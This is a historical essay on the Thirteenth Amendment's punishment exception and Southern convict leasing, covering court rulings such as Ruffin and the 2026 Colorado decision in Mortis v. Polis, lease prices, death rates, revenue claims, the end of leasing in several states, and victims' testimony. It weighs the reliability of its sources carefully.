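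A jury in Richmond found Ruffin guilty and the court sentenced him to hang. His lawyers' only argument on appeal was that Virginia's bill of rights promised a defendant a jury "of his vicinage", meaning his neighbourhood, so he should have been tried in Bath County or by a jury from there. In *Ruffin v. Commonwealth*, Christian replied for the court that the bill of rights governed "a society of freemen", and that a convicted felon had forfeited his liberty and kept only the personal rights the law gave him. "He is for the time being the slave of the State," Christian wrote, and *civiliter mortuus*, or dead in civil law.

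Christian did not need the word "slave" to decide the case. He pointed out that Virginia courts had long tried ordinary defendants before juries from other counties, and he saw no injustice to Ruffin, who as far as the record showed had never been in Bath County before the railway took him there. The opinion never mentions the Thirteenth Amendment, and nobody had asked the court whether the state could lease Ruffin. The case is therefore poor evidence of what the exception meant, but it does show how one senior judge saw prisoners six years after abolition.

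The case also shows that state criminal law protected a private contractor's control over leased convicts as if it were the state's own. Virginia punished with death any convict who killed a penitentiary guard, and Christian treated Swats as one, although a private contractor employed him. Christian reasoned that the penitentiary's walls, in the eye of the law, surrounded a convict wherever he went. The contractors had physical control of Ruffin but did not own him. He was the slave "of the State" and only during his sentence, and the contractors could not keep him beyond it.

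People who connect modern prisons to slavery often cite the phrase from *Ruffin*. AAIHS's *Slavery, the 13th Amendment, and Mass Incarceration*, a reply to Rael, quotes it as an open statement of what Black prisoners experienced from the leasing camps onwards. Later judges have mostly cited it as an example of a view the courts have abandoned. In *Lewis v. Casey* (1996), for instance, a Supreme Court justice contrasted it with the modern rule that a convict's loss of liberty "is not total".

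### States that have removed the exception

American prisons still require a great deal of work. Prisoners cook, clean and do laundry, and some work for local governments or private businesses. As of 2017 most programmes paid prisoners, but usually very little, and in the harshest cases the authorities withheld up to 80 per cent of their pay.

The campaign to end the exception has had the most success in the states. Rhode Island's constitution bans slavery with no exception for crime, and eight other states' constitutions had also done so by February 2026. Fifteen states still had an exception then, while the constitutions of the other 26 did not mention slavery or involuntary servitude.

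| State | Year | Vote in favour | What the new text expressly allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 2018 | 66% | Nothing |
| Nebraska | 2020 | 68% | Nothing |
| Utah | 2020 | 81% | The "otherwise lawful administration" of criminal justice |
| Alabama | 2022 | 76% | Nothing |
| Oregon | 2022 | 55% | Court or parole orders for education, treatment or community service |
| Tennessee | 2022 | 79% | Work by convicted prisoners |
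| Vermont | 2022 | 88% | Nothing |
| Nevada | 2024 | 61% | Nothing |

The percentages overstate the agreement on prison labour. Alabamians voted on a whole revised constitution, not on the exception alone. Utah's text removes the exception but then restores something like it by exempting the lawful administration of criminal justice, which includes running prisons. Vermont's old clause was unusual because it let the law bind adults to service for unpaid "debts, damages, fines, costs, or the like", which is close to the method Southern counties used against people who could not pay a vagrancy fine.

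In 2022, Louisiana voters rejected a measure to remove the exception from their state constitution, and Californians rejected a similar one in 2024. Representative Nikema Williams and Senator Jeff Merkley introduced resolutions in 2021 to remove the exception from the Thirteenth Amendment, but Congress did not pass them.

### Mortis v. Polis

Colorado is the best place to see what removing the exception changes, because prisoners there sued the state. According to Courthouse News, Colorado's original constitutional clause had allowed involuntary servitude as a punishment since 1877. Amendment A, the 2018 ballot measure to remove the exception, stated that the state "should not have the power to compel individuals to labor against their will" and that the aim was not to take away legitimate opportunities to work.

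The Department of Corrections, which holds about 18,000 people in 21 prisons, changed none of its work rules. State law still required every prisoner to work, and those who refused faced penalties. Harold Mortis, who had asthma and had worked in a crowded prison kitchen during the COVID-19 pandemic, sued the governor and the department in February 2022 on behalf of all Colorado prisoners. The central question in the case was how much pressure makes work involuntary.

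In October 2022 the court ruled that losing television, snacks, phone calls, family visits or time off a sentence did not by itself amount to involuntary servitude, but that force, solitary confinement or long periods locked in a cell might. After a trial in October 2025, Judge Sarah Wallace of Denver District Court ruled in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2026), dated 13 February, that it was unconstitutional to punish a prisoner for failing to work by isolating him in a cell for more than 22 hours a day for more than two days, or more than three if the period included a weekend.

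Wallace used the Supreme Court's definition of involuntary servitude from *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), which is making someone work by using or threatening physical or legal coercion. The department said that solitary confinement was not an available penalty for refusing work, but the evidence showed two ways around this rule.

Prison staff could charge a prisoner twice for the same refusal. Nadia Reed finished a kitchen shift in June 2020 and refused an order to stay longer. Two other prisoners refused at the same time. Officers shackled and strip-searched her, charged her with both failure to work and creating a disruption, and held her in a cell for 23 hours a day for 14 days. According to the department's own records, she had only refused to work. Staff could also isolate someone while they investigated a charge or arranged a transfer. Timothy West spent eight days in isolation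 over what he described as a misunderstanding about a changed start time.

Wallace rejected some of the prisoners' claims. David Turner and Casey Lowe spent about 20 hours a day in their cells after missing shifts, but they could leave for meals, showers, the toilet and exercise, and she found that this was not involuntary servitude. She found that fear of transfer to a stricter prison pushed people to work but wasn't involuntary servitude either. She still counted these lesser pressures as background when judging whether a prisoner could really refuse to work.

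Mortis himself never received a disciplinary charge or spent a day in isolation for refusing work. He had only been threatened, and the ruling rests on that threat. Between December 2018 and May 2023 the department held 1,072 disciplinary hearings for failure to work, but Wallace acknowledged that isolation might be the exception. She was persuaded because officials testified that the treatment of Reed and West had followed policy, so any prisoner could face the same. That testimony is stronger evidence than the number of prisoners who testified, which was only five.

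Officials' second defence was that a prisoner's sentence was the punishment and work was for rehabilitation, so abolishing servitude "as punishment" had changed nothing. Wallace replied that, on this view, nothing would limit what the department could do to someone who refused to work. The argument would also weaken the position of any state relying on the federal exception, which covers only servitude imposed as a punishment for crime. *Administrative Enslavement*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, describes defendants whose own lawyers apparently never mentioned that they would face forced labour. If nobody mentioned forced labour in court, it is hard to say that the court imposed it as a punishment.

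The order barred the department from using this kind of isolation, or the threat of it, to make people work. Wallace delayed the order for 28 days so that the state could appeal. In April, Wallace's *Order Re* (2026) narrowed the ban on double charges, allowing officers to bring a second charge only for conduct separate from refusing to work. It left the rest of the February ruling in place. The department told Bolts that it believed it had been following the state constitution all along (*Judge Orders Colorado to Stop Throwing Prisoners in Solitary for Refusing to Work*).

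Colorado prisons can therefore still require work and take away privileges from prisoners who refuse, even though the state removed the exception from its constitution. The change gave prisoners a limit, enforceable by a judge, on how prisons can compel them to work. The ruling came from one trial court and concerns only Colorado's constitution.

### Angola's farm line

Louisiana's largest prison, the state penitentiary at Angola, is on former plantation land, and prisoners on its "farm line" work the fields by hand. In May 2026, a court ruled on the farm line under the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments, rather than the Thirteenth. Eighth Amendment cases concern whether the treatment of prisoners is cruel, so a state that loses one can still make prisoners work. Louisiana's constitution still allows involuntary servitude as a punishment for crime, and the state's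 prisoners have no state right like the one Mortis used.

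## Convict leasing in contracts, accounts and death records

Samuel James, a former Confederate officer, took Louisiana's convict lease in 1870 and worked prisoners on his plantation, Angola, which the state later ran itself. His heirs kept the lease until the state took its prisoners back in 1901. Other Southern states made similar deals, and their contracts, ledgers, inspectors' reports and death registers still exist. These records are most convincing where they reflect badly on the officials and lessees who wrote them.

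### From conviction to the mine

On 11 April 1903 a court in Jefferson County, Alabama, which includes Birmingham, convicted a black miner named John Clarke of "gaming". Blackmon (2001) traced him through county and state records for *Hard Time*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation.

1. The court fined Clarke, who could not pay. Working off the fine would take 10 days.
2. The county added fees for the sheriff, the clerk and the witnesses, which came to another 104 days.
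3. The county hired him out to Sloss-Sheffield Steel & Iron for $9 a month, and such payments went towards the fees.
4. The company put him to work in its mines. Lessees like Sloss-Sheffield ran their own prisons and supplied the food, clothing and guards.
5. One month and three days later, falling rock crushed him to death.

The fees accounted for 104 of Clarke's 114 days. Sheriffs, deputies and some court officials got most of their income from fees like these, so they earned more by arresting more people. On 2 November 1907 the sheriff of Shelby County, J. L. Walthall, received $373.50 for 65 cases, about $5.75 each. Sheriffs could also keep any money left over from the allowance for feeding prisoners. Alabama's top prison official, J. M. Carmichael, reported in 1904 that hundreds of people sentenced to hard labour "would never be arrested except for the matter of fees involved".

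Competition between employers could shorten a person's service under Mississippi's vagrancy act, but not under leasing, where the court set the term and companies bid money.

### Price, food, guards and escapes

States priced convicts in different ways. Georgia's first lease, in 1868, gave a railway contractor, William Fort, "one hundred able bodied and healthy Negro convicts" for $2,500, or $25 each. A second hundred cost him and a partner only $1,000. Tennessee leased its whole prison. *The Convict Lease System in the Southern States*, an essay that the novelist George W. Cable based largely on the states' own prison reports, describes the terms Tennessee advertised in 1883. The lease would run for six years at a minimum of $100,000 a year, and the lessee would pay every expense except the salaries of five kinds of officer. The Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad Company (TCI) got the lease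 in 1884 for $101,000 a year, or about $6.50 a month for each of the roughly 1,300 prisoners the state then held.

Alabama charged a monthly price for each convict, which depended on how officials graded his health and how much coal he could dig. In 1897 TCI paid $18.50 a month for a "first class" state convict and $9 for a "dead hand", the weakest grade. State rules of 1901 required a first-class man to cut and load four tons a day to avoid a whipping, and a dead hand one ton. By about 1917 the monthly price had risen to $93.12 for a first-class man and $63.12 for a dead hand.

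In return for the labour, lessees generally had to feed, clothe and house the prisoners (Howell 2017, *Convict Leasing*). Georgia's notice to its lessees required them to remove shackles promptly "in all cases of severe illness" and to take prisoners off the chain on Sundays. These rules were meant to protect prisoners, but they also show that lessees kept men in chains the rest of the time.

Some states fined lessees for escapes. Alabama charged $150 for each escaped prisoner. South Carolina also had a penalty, but in 1881 its lessees owed the state about $25,000 in unpaid penalties. Escapes were still common. About 630 prisoners worked at Tennessee's outside camps in the year to December 1881, and officials recorded 49 escapes. In a comparable year, 63 of the 18,400 people held in state prisons outside the lease system escaped.

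Enforcement of the other terms was weak. In 1886, a committee of Georgia's legislature inspected two camps run by Joseph E. Brown, a US senator and former governor. It recommended that his company "be more careful" and that the governor consider removing a cruel whipping boss, but it required neither, according to Who Built America?'s *Joint Penitentiary Committee Report Excerpt*.

Subleasing weakened supervision further, because the government's contract was with one company while another decided how long the prisoners worked and who whipped them. TCI subleased most of its Tennessee convicts to smaller mining companies, and Cable found the practice in Arkansas, Mississippi and Louisiana too. Mississippi's lease let the holder put anyone sentenced to ten years or less to "any private labor or employment" in the state.

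### State and county prisoners in Alabama

In Alabama, the state leased people convicted of felonies, and counties leased people convicted of misdemeanours. According to Carmack (2020), Alabama had already leased white prisoners before the Civil War. According to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Convict-Lease System*, the state began charging monthly fees in 1875, during a fiscal crisis, and made $11,000 to $12,000 in the first year. Counties then made their own deals, and one newspaper count found that 51 of the 67 counties leased prisoners.

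From 1883 state inspectors were supposed to check the camps. They achieved little at first, but from 1885 a new chief inspector, Reginald Dawson, reduced workloads and punishments and gave each state prisoner a card with his release date, so he could complain if the company kept him too long. County prisoners had much less protection, and their release date also depended on costs that officials calculated. In one 1898 report on county convicts, the most common entry for offence was "Not given".

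Black people made up 87.5 per cent of Alabama's state convicts in 1896 but 44.8 per cent of the state's residents, according to the Alabama Department of Archives & History's *Alabama Convict Labor Revenue and Demographics, 1896* (2021).

### Who leased the prisoners

Coal companies were the largest lessees in Alabama. Pratt Coal and Iron, TCI and Sloss received almost exclusive rights to the state's prisoners after 1883, and in 1888 TCI won a ten-year contract for every able-bodied state convict. U.S. Steel bought TCI in 1907. In Georgia, Brown worked convicts in his mines in Dade County.

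Railways used leased men for cutting, tunnelling and grading. North Carolina sent prisoners to six railways in 1879 and 1880, including the Western North Carolina, where they dug the Swannanoa tunnel. Virginia sent prisoners to the Richmond and Alleghany. Sugar mattered most in Texas, where the planters Edward Cunningham and Littleberry Ellis took over the state's prisoners in 1878. In a review of Matthew Mancini's history of leasing, *One Dies, Get Another*, Brinkley (1999) reports that about half of Texas's prisoners were black, and that black prisoners went to the sugar plantations while white and Latino prisoners got less dangerous work.

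Florida moved its leased convicts from railways to phosphate mines, lumber and turpentine, which is made from pine resin. From 1910 all its state prisoners were in turpentine and lumber camps. Prison Culture's *The Slaves of Turpentine* (2011) reprints a 1914 magazine article that called life in the camps worse than exile. Smaller buyers leased people convicted of misdemeanours. An essay reprinted by the Archives of Women's Political Communication lists farms, sawmills and brickyards among the businesses that bid for them.

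### What governments earned

The best-known figures on leasing revenue come from Brinkley's review, which reports that convicts brought in 10 per cent of Alabama's total revenue in 1883 and 73 per cent in 1898. The Alabama Digital Humanities Center's *Convict Lease System* repeats much of the review almost word for word, so it does not independently support these figures.

The 73 per cent cannot be a share of all state revenue. The archives department found from the State Treasurer's annual reports that convicts brought in 2 to 7 per cent of state revenue from the 1870s to 1895. The peak came in 1918, when the convict department paid in $2,115,019, or 25 per cent of all state funds and 40.4 per cent of the general fund.

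Lease prices also cast doubt on the claim that convict leasing supplied 73 per cent of Alabama's revenue. The state had 1,710 prisoners in the mines in 1896. Even if all of them had been leased at the first-class rate of $18.50 a month, they would have brought in about $380,000 a year. For that to be 73 per cent of state revenue, Alabama would have had to run on about $520,000, or roughly 30 cents per resident. Income from county prisoners cannot fill the gap, because it went to the counties. The 73 per cent may be a share of some smaller account, or an error. Brinkley gives no table, and the figure should not be used until someone finds one.

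Equal Justice Initiative's *A Different Kind of Slavery* puts prison labour's earnings in 1912 at $1 million, about a third of state revenue. But the archives' total for state revenue over the four years ending in 1914 is $24.6 million, so $1 million would be about a sixth of an average year's revenue. The $1 million was also probably not all profit, because the state began running the prison mines and selling the coal itself in 1912. Net profit from convicts over the four years was $2.2 million, or 9 per cent of revenue.

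Other states earned much less. North Carolina's warden reported that over two years convicts had earned $678.78 more than the prison department cost. For much of the period, Arkansas paid companies to take its prisoners. These states mainly wanted to avoid spending money on prisons, and even a lease that brought in nothing saved a government the cost of cells, guards and food. Clark's *The Abolition of the Convict Lease System in Alabama, 1913-1928* (1949) likewise traces Alabama's lease to the belief that prisons should pay for themselves.

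### How many prisoners died

Death counts are hard to compare without the number of prisoners. At the Pratt Mines, 58 convicts died in 1908 and 18 in 1911, but part of that drop may reflect Alabama cutting the number of state prisoners there during 1911. The table gives annual death rates, with the number of prisoners where the sources report it. Alabama's rates for 1894–1896 are the deaths over two years divided by the number of prisoners in 1896, then halved.

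| Prisoners | Period | Number | Annual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, inside the penitentiary | Year to September 1881 | About 600 | 1.5% |
| Virginia, leased to a railway | Year to September 1881 | 260 | 8.5%, or 11% with accidents |
| North Carolina, leased to railways | 1879–1880 | 776 | 11.5% |
| Texas, railway building | 1879–1880 | Not given | 4.7% |
| Texas, plantations | 1879–1880 | Not given | 4.9% |
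| Texas, wood-cutting camps | 1879–1880 | Not given | Over 25% |
| Mississippi, outside gangs | 1880–1881 | Not given | Over 8% |
| Louisiana, all prisoners | 1881 | Not given | 14% |
| Alabama, state prisoners in mines | 1894–1896 | 1,710 | 6.8% |
| Alabama, county prisoners in mines | 1894–1896 | 745 | 12.1% |

Brinkley reports that leased convicts died at about ten times the rate of prisoners in states without leasing. Cable put the usual death rate in well-run American prisons at about a third of the Texas railway rate, or roughly 1.6 per cent. On that basis, leased prisoners in most of these places died at three to nine times the usual rate. Georgia's rate had fallen by half by 1880, to about twice the usual rate. Ten times is therefore too high as a general figure, although the rate in the Texas wood-cutting camps was higher still.

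Virginia provides the best comparison, because both groups came from one state's prison in one year. The railway was meant to get able-bodied men, so its convicts probably started out healthier than those left inside, yet they died more than five times as often. The president of Sloss-Sheffield explained deaths at his company's mines by saying that "the negro dies faster", and the Virginia comparison also counts against that explanation.

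Conditions inside prisons also killed convicts. In 1880 as many people died inside North Carolina's penitentiary as in New York's Auburn and Sing Sing prisons combined, which held eight times as many prisoners. The North Carolina count excludes men who came back dying from the railways. The warden described unheated temporary buildings that the state had been too poor or too stingy to replace.

Cable also thought that hardly anyone survived ten years as a leased convict. Among the 117 people on Mississippi's roll in December 1881 with fixed sentences of ten years or more, nobody had served eleven years. But Cable also records many pardons and escapes, which took people off the roll too, so the time served by the remaining prisoners doesn't show how many others had died.

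### Why a lessee might let prisoners die

Mancini's explanation of these deaths, as Brinkley presents it, is economic. A lessee could replace a dead prisoner at almost no cost, so every dollar he spent on food, shelter or medicine reduced his profit. A slaveholder had bought his workers, so he risked losing money if he neglected them.

An example with invented figures shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose better food, dry quarters and a doctor cost $40 a year per worker and cut his annual risk of death from 10 per cent to 3 per cent. A slave owner paid $1,200 for the worker. A lessee pays $12 a month in rent and makes $15 a month in profit. If a prisoner dies, the lessee stops paying rent and gets a replacement within a month.

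| | Owner | Lessee |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the worker dies | $1,200 | $15 |
| Expected yearly loss without the care | $120 | $1.50 |
| Expected yearly loss with the care | $36 | $0.45 |
| Saving from the care | $84 | $1.05 |
| Cost of the care | $40 | $40 |
| Net result of providing it | Gains $44 | Loses $38.95 |

The care pays for itself only if a death costs the employer more than about $570. At Alabama's rate, an escape would cost the lessee $150 and a death $15, so he would spend on guards and chains before doctors. When a prisoner died, the state's rules required only that the company bury him decently if his family did not claim the body.

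In the example, care only prevents deaths. If the lessee must keep paying rent for a sick man, each month of sickness costs him $27 in rent and lost profit, so care that also prevented illness would pay for itself if it saved six or seven weeks of work a year. But the lessee could avoid this cost by getting rid of the sick, and Alabama's coal companies often sent sick or dying prisoners home.

County governments had some financial reason to keep prisoners alive. At $9 a month, Clarke's 114 days would have brought in about $34. His death after 33 days cost the county about $24, but a sheriff could replace the income by arresting someone else.

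Alabama's county prisoners died more often than its state prisoners, which fits the argument. County terms were usually short, and a company had less to gain from keeping a man healthy if he would leave in four months. But state inspectors also protected state prisoners better, which could explain the same difference. The Texas figures are harder to explain by ownership alone. No lessee there owned his prisoners, yet the death rate in the wood-cutting camps was more than five times that on the railways. Total deaths fell after the state closed those camps. The kind of work and the place mattered, and officials could reduce deaths without changing who owned the workers.

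Ownership did not guarantee good treatment. Some slaveholders beat people to death, and many hired slaves out to railways and mines, where the hirer had a short-term interest much like a convict lessee's. But the slave's owner had a financial reason to make the hirer pay for a death, while the state had no money invested in a convict.

### The value of skilled convicts

Companies did not, however, see all prisoners as interchangeable. A new miner could not cut four tons of coal a day, as an experienced one could, and Alabama's lease prices reflected this. Companies also paid prisoners for coal they dug beyond their daily task. By one estimate, half of those released stayed on as miners around Birmingham.

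Replacements were not always available. When the number of state convicts at TCI fell below the 400 that Alabama had promised, a vice president wrote to ask for 30 or 40 more. In September 1911 the company's mine superintendent protested that losing its convicts would "deplete our organization", even though TCI was paying "a great big price" for them. TCI wrote these letters to win a contract, so they may exaggerate its need, but it would have had little reason to write them if it could easily have found other workers.

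Companies had a reason to keep skilled prisoners alive, but also a reason to delay their release. According to Encyclopedia of Alabama, coal officials often filed false reports of bad conduct to lengthen the sentences of experienced miners. This came closer to ownership than the original lease did, because the company now influenced when a prisoner's service ended.

### Coal Creek and the end of leasing in Tennessee

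Leasing ended in Tennessee because free miners made it too expensive. In April 1891 a mining company at Briceville, in the Coal Creek valley, shut down in a dispute over pay in company scrip and the weighing of coal. It then demanded that its miners sign a contract giving up union activity, and they refused. On 5 July it reopened with convicts subleased from the Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad Company (TCI) and tore down miners' houses to build a stockade for the convicts.

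On the night of 14 July about 300 armed miners surrounded the stockade. The guards surrendered, and the miners put the convicts on a train to Knoxville. Governor John Buchanan brought the convicts back with the state militia. On 20 July about 2,000 miners removed them again, along with the convicts at a nearby mine. Buchanan promised to ask the legislature to repeal the lease law, but in September legislators made it a felony to interfere with leasing.

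The miners' allies also went to court, arguing that a leased convict was being held in an illegal prison because the state did not control it. The Tennessee Supreme Court ruled against them in October 1891, largely reasoning that the state had to honour its contract. Within weeks, miners burned two stockades and freed more than 450 convicts. Fighting broke out again in August 1892, and the militia arrested hundreds of people.

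Keeping soldiers in the valleys cost the state at least as much as it earned from the lease. The legislature decided to let TCI's contract run out, which it did at the end of 1895. Some accounts give 1894 as the year leasing ended, but Brinkley gives 1896, which fits the contract. The state then built Brushy Mountain prison on coal land and had convicts mine coal there for the state. Free miners no longer had to compete with convicts leased to their own employers, but convict-dug coal was still sold on the market.

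### Georgia in 1908 and Alabama in 1928

Georgia ended leasing in 1908. Newspapers had exposed its camps for decades, but Brinkley, following Mancini, thinks the exposure mattered less than political reform and the rising price of leases. Once the state stopped giving leases to favoured families and made companies compete, bids rose until a convict cost about as much as a free worker, and lessees lost their main advantage. The state then sent prisoners to work in chain gangs on county roads.

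TCI seems to have considered more than price when it hired convicts. Its president told Alabama officials in 1911 that the "chief inducement" was a certain supply of coal in case of "labor troubles". An employer worried about strikes might pay as much for a convict as for a free miner, or more. Convicts did sometimes strike, though they risked a whipping. Who Built America?'s *Convict Leasing in the South* reports that 109 of them struck at Brown's Georgia mines in July 1886.

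Alabama kept leasing convicts for another twenty years. In 1911 an explosion at the Banner mine killed more than 120 prisoners, and in 1924 a prisoner died after guards lowered him into a vat of boiling water, which led to an investigation. Bibb Graves campaigned for governor on a promise to end leasing, took office in 1927 and kept the promise by the end of June 1928.

Convict leasing was still making money for Alabama in the years before it ended, according to the state's accounts. Net profit from convicts was $2.6 million in the four years to 1918 and $3.3 million in the four years to 1926. But total state revenue more than tripled between those periods, so the convicts' share fell from 9 per cent to 3 per cent, which made leasing much easier for a governor to give up.

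Mississippi stopped leasing state prisoners at the end of 1894, six years after a House committee condemned the system in every form the state had tried (Mt. Zion Memorial Fund, 2017). It bought farms instead, including the land that became Parchman prison in 1901, and grew cotton for sale. On state farms and chain gangs, the government kept everything prisoners produced and bore whatever small loss a death caused. Brinkley concludes that prisoners' lives changed little. Their labour was still forced, but companies could no longer profit by buying it from a sheriff.

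### What the books leave out

The financial records mostly document debts between companies and governments. Alabama's hire ledgers list the date, amount and reason for each charge to a company, according to SNAC's *Convict hire ledgers, 1885-1913*. They do not record what a prisoner's coal was worth, so they don't show how much a company made from him. Lessees kept that information private. When sent a list of questions about his prison, the lessee Zeb Ward replied that its business was "my private business" and that his bookkeeper had no time to answer.

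Death records have other gaps. The six volumes described in AccessGenealogy's *Alabama, U.S., Death Record of State Convicts, 1843-1951* cover state convicts, but county prisoners died at a higher rate. A prisoner whom a company sent home to die might not appear in any count of its dead. Pardons had the same effect. Texas pardoned 100 people in two years, and nearly a quarter of them were hopelessly ill or disabled. In North Carolina, 21 men died in the penitentiary after returning from the railways, and Cable had to move their deaths to the railways' total.

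Even when officials recorded a death, they often did not explain it. Tennessee's list gives causes such as "Killed" and "Found dead", and many entries are blank. The warden had recommended releasing Zach Boyd, who was serving a life sentence and dying of dropsy, but Cable could not find him on the list of the dead or the list of the living. Some prisoners were recorded as white when they escaped and as "colored" when they were recaptured.

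Official inspections could also contradict each other. Alabama's inspectors reported in 1880 that convicts were generally "kindly and humanely treated". Two years later a new warden found filthy prisons without enough water and men too frightened to talk to him. Another official inquiry, the Alabama Department of Archives and History's *Report of Joint Committee to Enquire into the Treatment of Convicts*, found prisoners well fed and well clothed. The new warden's account deserves more weight because he had less reason than the inspectors to defend the old management and was criticising a system he had to run.

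Writers have often copied one another's figures. Ida B. Wells took many of hers from Cable in 1893, as the text in Abolition Notes' *The Convict Lease System* shows, so those figures do not independently confirm his. Counts of the Banner dead still range from 123 to nearly 130, and writers disagree about how many were black. Officials counted those deaths at the time, but for many men who died in smaller camps, the remaining evidence is a grave or what other prisoners told investigators.

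## Testimony, investigations and graves

### A peon's life story

On 25 February 1904 the New York magazine The Independent published *The New Slavery in the South*, the life story of a Black worker from Georgia whose employer had locked him up for nearly three years over a debt of $165. He could not write his own name. According to the editor's note, he dictated the story to a representative of the magazine, who corrected his grammar and prepared the text for publication. The magazine withheld his name and his employers' names.

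The man was born in Elbert County, in north-east Georgia, during the Civil War. When he was about ten, his uncle hired him out to a planter, "the Captain", who had owned his mother. At seventeen or eighteen he slipped away to work for a neighbour at forty cents a day. Before sunset the Captain arrived with a law officer and told the neighbour that the boy "belongs to me until he is twenty-one". The Captain took him back and had a foreman give him thirty lashes.

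As an adult he worked under one-year contracts at $3.50 a week, then signed for ten years with the Captain's son, a politician he calls the Senator. Soon afterwards the Senator leased about forty convicts from the state and built a stockade for them. The free workers held a meeting and sent a man to say they wanted to quit, but the Senator threatened to lock them up too. When the ten years ended, the plantation's storekeeper told each man that he owed at least $100. The men put their marks on an acknowledgement of debt because the Senator had said they could leave if they did. That night a constable and ten or twelve white men locked them in a stockade, and in the morning guards told the men they had agreed to work until they paid their debts.

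At his old wage, $165 was about 47 weeks' pay. While he worked off the debt, one of the white bosses took his wife as a mistress, and someone gave his nine-year-old son, whom he never saw again, to a family in South Carolina.

Without names, the story is hard to check against other records, but its dates are consistent. A man born about 1863 would have turned 21 about 1884. Five annual contracts, a ten-year contract and almost three years in the stockade take him to about 1902. He also said only about ten people died there in his last ten years, far fewer than in most camps with surviving death records, and someone inventing a horror story would probably have chosen a higher number.

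Other details may have come from the magazine. He lists the costs that the state paid under the lease, including inquests and litigation, which a field hand with no schooling is unlikely to have known. He gives the price of a convict as about $200 a year. Totals in the journalist Charles Edward Russell's *A Burglar in the Making* (1908) work out to $187 for 1907, but the Senator's camp opened about 1890, when Georgia's leases were cheaper. Russell's article retold an anonymous former convict's story, and his editor asked readers to take the parts he had not verified "upon faith".

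*America's Twentieth Century Slavery* (Blackmon, Washington Monthly, 2013) places the 1904 narrator at Kinderlou, a plantation near Valdosta in far south Georgia. This is probably a mistake. The narrator said a boss took him by buggy over the river into South Carolina, which borders Elbert County but is well over 100 miles from Valdosta. He also said some convicts came from "'way down in the turpentine district" in south Georgia, an odd phrase for someone who lived there.

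His account is reliable on what he saw and suffered, but less so on what he heard, such as his claim that white men paid women to lure Black men into arrests for adultery. History Matters' *A Georgia Sharecropper's Story of Forced Labor ca. 1900* reprints the account to illustrate the sexual exploitation of Black women under peonage, but we know what happened to his wife only from him.

### Carrie Kinsey's letter

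Carrie Kinsey, a Black woman in Bainbridge, Georgia, wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, and her letter reached the White House on 31 July 1903. A man had hired her brother James Robinson, who was about fourteen, promising to look after him and pay her five dollars a month. He sold the boy to "Macree", who had kept him working "in prison" for twelve months, according to the transcription on Google Arts & Culture. Kinsey's parents were dead, and she asked the president to help her get her brother back.

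No one edited Kinsey's words, although modern transcriptions differ slightly in the spelling and in her closing plea. Blackmon calls the case an abduction, but by Kinsey's own account the victim was first hired and then sold.

White House staff sent Kinsey's letter to the Justice Department, which filed it as number 12007 and did nothing. That summer a federal prosecutor in Macon found that the McRee family, which owned Kinderlou, was buying people from sheriffs and other officers in at least six other counties, some of whom had not been tried. When the McRees heard about the investigation, they released the workers they were holding, and at least forty fled immediately. A grand jury indicted the McRee brothers in November. These findings make Kinsey's account believable, but no official connected her letter to the case. Blackmon has searched census and cemetery records for James without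 learning what happened to him.

Her letter is one of thousands in the National Archives. A minister in North Carolina, L. R. Farmer, wrote that someone had kidnapped his daughter, and asked whether the law let people whip Black workers and forbid them to leave "without a pass". Letters like these came mostly from relatives and neighbours, since a prisoner in a stockade had little chance of posting one. The files are therefore better evidence about families that could write than about how common such cases were.

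### Georgia's inquiry of 1908

In the summer of 1908, Georgia's legislators appointed three senators and five representatives to investigate the state's convict system. A newspaper, *The Georgian*, had just published its own investigation, and the state's convict leases were due to expire the following March. The committee sat for 28 days and heard 138 witnesses under oath, with a stenographer recording their testimony, according to its report in the Georgia Senate's *Journal of the Senate of the State of Georgia* (1908).

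Thirteen of the witnesses were former convicts. Wardens, lessees and their employees outnumbered them by about four to one, and the committee listed no serving prisoners. The committee thought it "almost impossible" to get evidence of cruelty from people still in custody. Legislators had seen why on a visit to the Lookout Mountain mines in November 1907, when a convict tried to complain to them and the warden cursed him in front of them. *Georgia's Disgrace* (1908), a report in the socialist newspaper *Weekly People*, says that falling slate had broken the man's arm and nobody had treated it.

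The committee compared what former prisoners and other witnesses said about deaths with the official explanations. The table combines information from the committee's report and the Weekly People's account of the hearings.

| Prisoner | Witnesses' account | Official explanation | Committee's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe Winn, a white boy who spilled hot coffee on a warden's hog | 68 lashes; dead within a week | Pneumonia, then consumption | He died eight weeks after the whipping, probably of consumption, but the whipping was cruel |
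| Peter Harris, a Black prisoner at a brickworks | Warden whipped him to death | Drank too much cold water while overheated | Cause unsettled, but it was cruel to whip a sick man and put him on the hottest work |
| A Black prisoner at Jakin | Warden wrapped him in blankets and shut him in a box | Congestion of the lungs | Warden sweated him to death |

Former prisoners could get details wrong, as Winn's case shows. But a death certificate could be medically correct and still omit what the warden had done. The man at Jakin had been dead for a year before a former prisoner told the newspapers how he died, although inspectors had visited the camp several times.

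The committee gave reasons for believing the former convicts. Most described cruelty to other people, which they had less reason to exaggerate, and in every case someone else confirmed that a punishment took place. The committee also pointed out that many of these witnesses were white. This would have reassured legislators in 1908, but it means the committee heard little from the Black prisoners who did most of the work.

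The strongest evidence of overwork came from a warden named Ivey, who oversaw about fifty convicts at a brickyard. According to his own testimony and reports, he could go weeks or months there with one or two whippings or none. After the same squad moved to the Lookout Mountain mine, he soon gave 25 or more whippings a month, many for "idleness" or failing to finish a task. Since the men and the warden were the same, the difference most likely came from the mine, where the lessee's foreman set the tasks and reported anyone who fell short.

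Neither state inspector had properly examined those tasks. One was 73 and swore that he never expected to enter a mine. The other went about a hundred yards into a mine and turned back because the mud would have ruined his only suit. A July 1908 newspaper page in Georgia Historic Newspapers (1908) reported that the camps aired bedding only when a legislative committee was due.

The official reports probably understate the number of whippings. R. A. Keith, a white former convict who had done clerical work at the Durham mines, testified that he was told to report one whipping in ten. He had sued the lessees and won $2,000, so he was not a neutral witness, but the committee also doubted the reports. It found that lessees had been paying nearly all the deputy wardens, in some cases more than twice what the state paid them.

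Politics also shaped the inquiry. On the day the committee reported, Governor Hoke Smith told legislators that leasing should end and proposed that counties use the convicts to build roads. The committee found private camps cruel but said harsh whippings were rare in county road camps, though it admitted it had not had time to investigate those camps thoroughly. This finding suited the governor's plan. The Weekly People reported that Daniel Long, a sixteen-year-old whose skin had been torn by whipping at a county road camp, came to the hearing with his mother and showed his scarred back.

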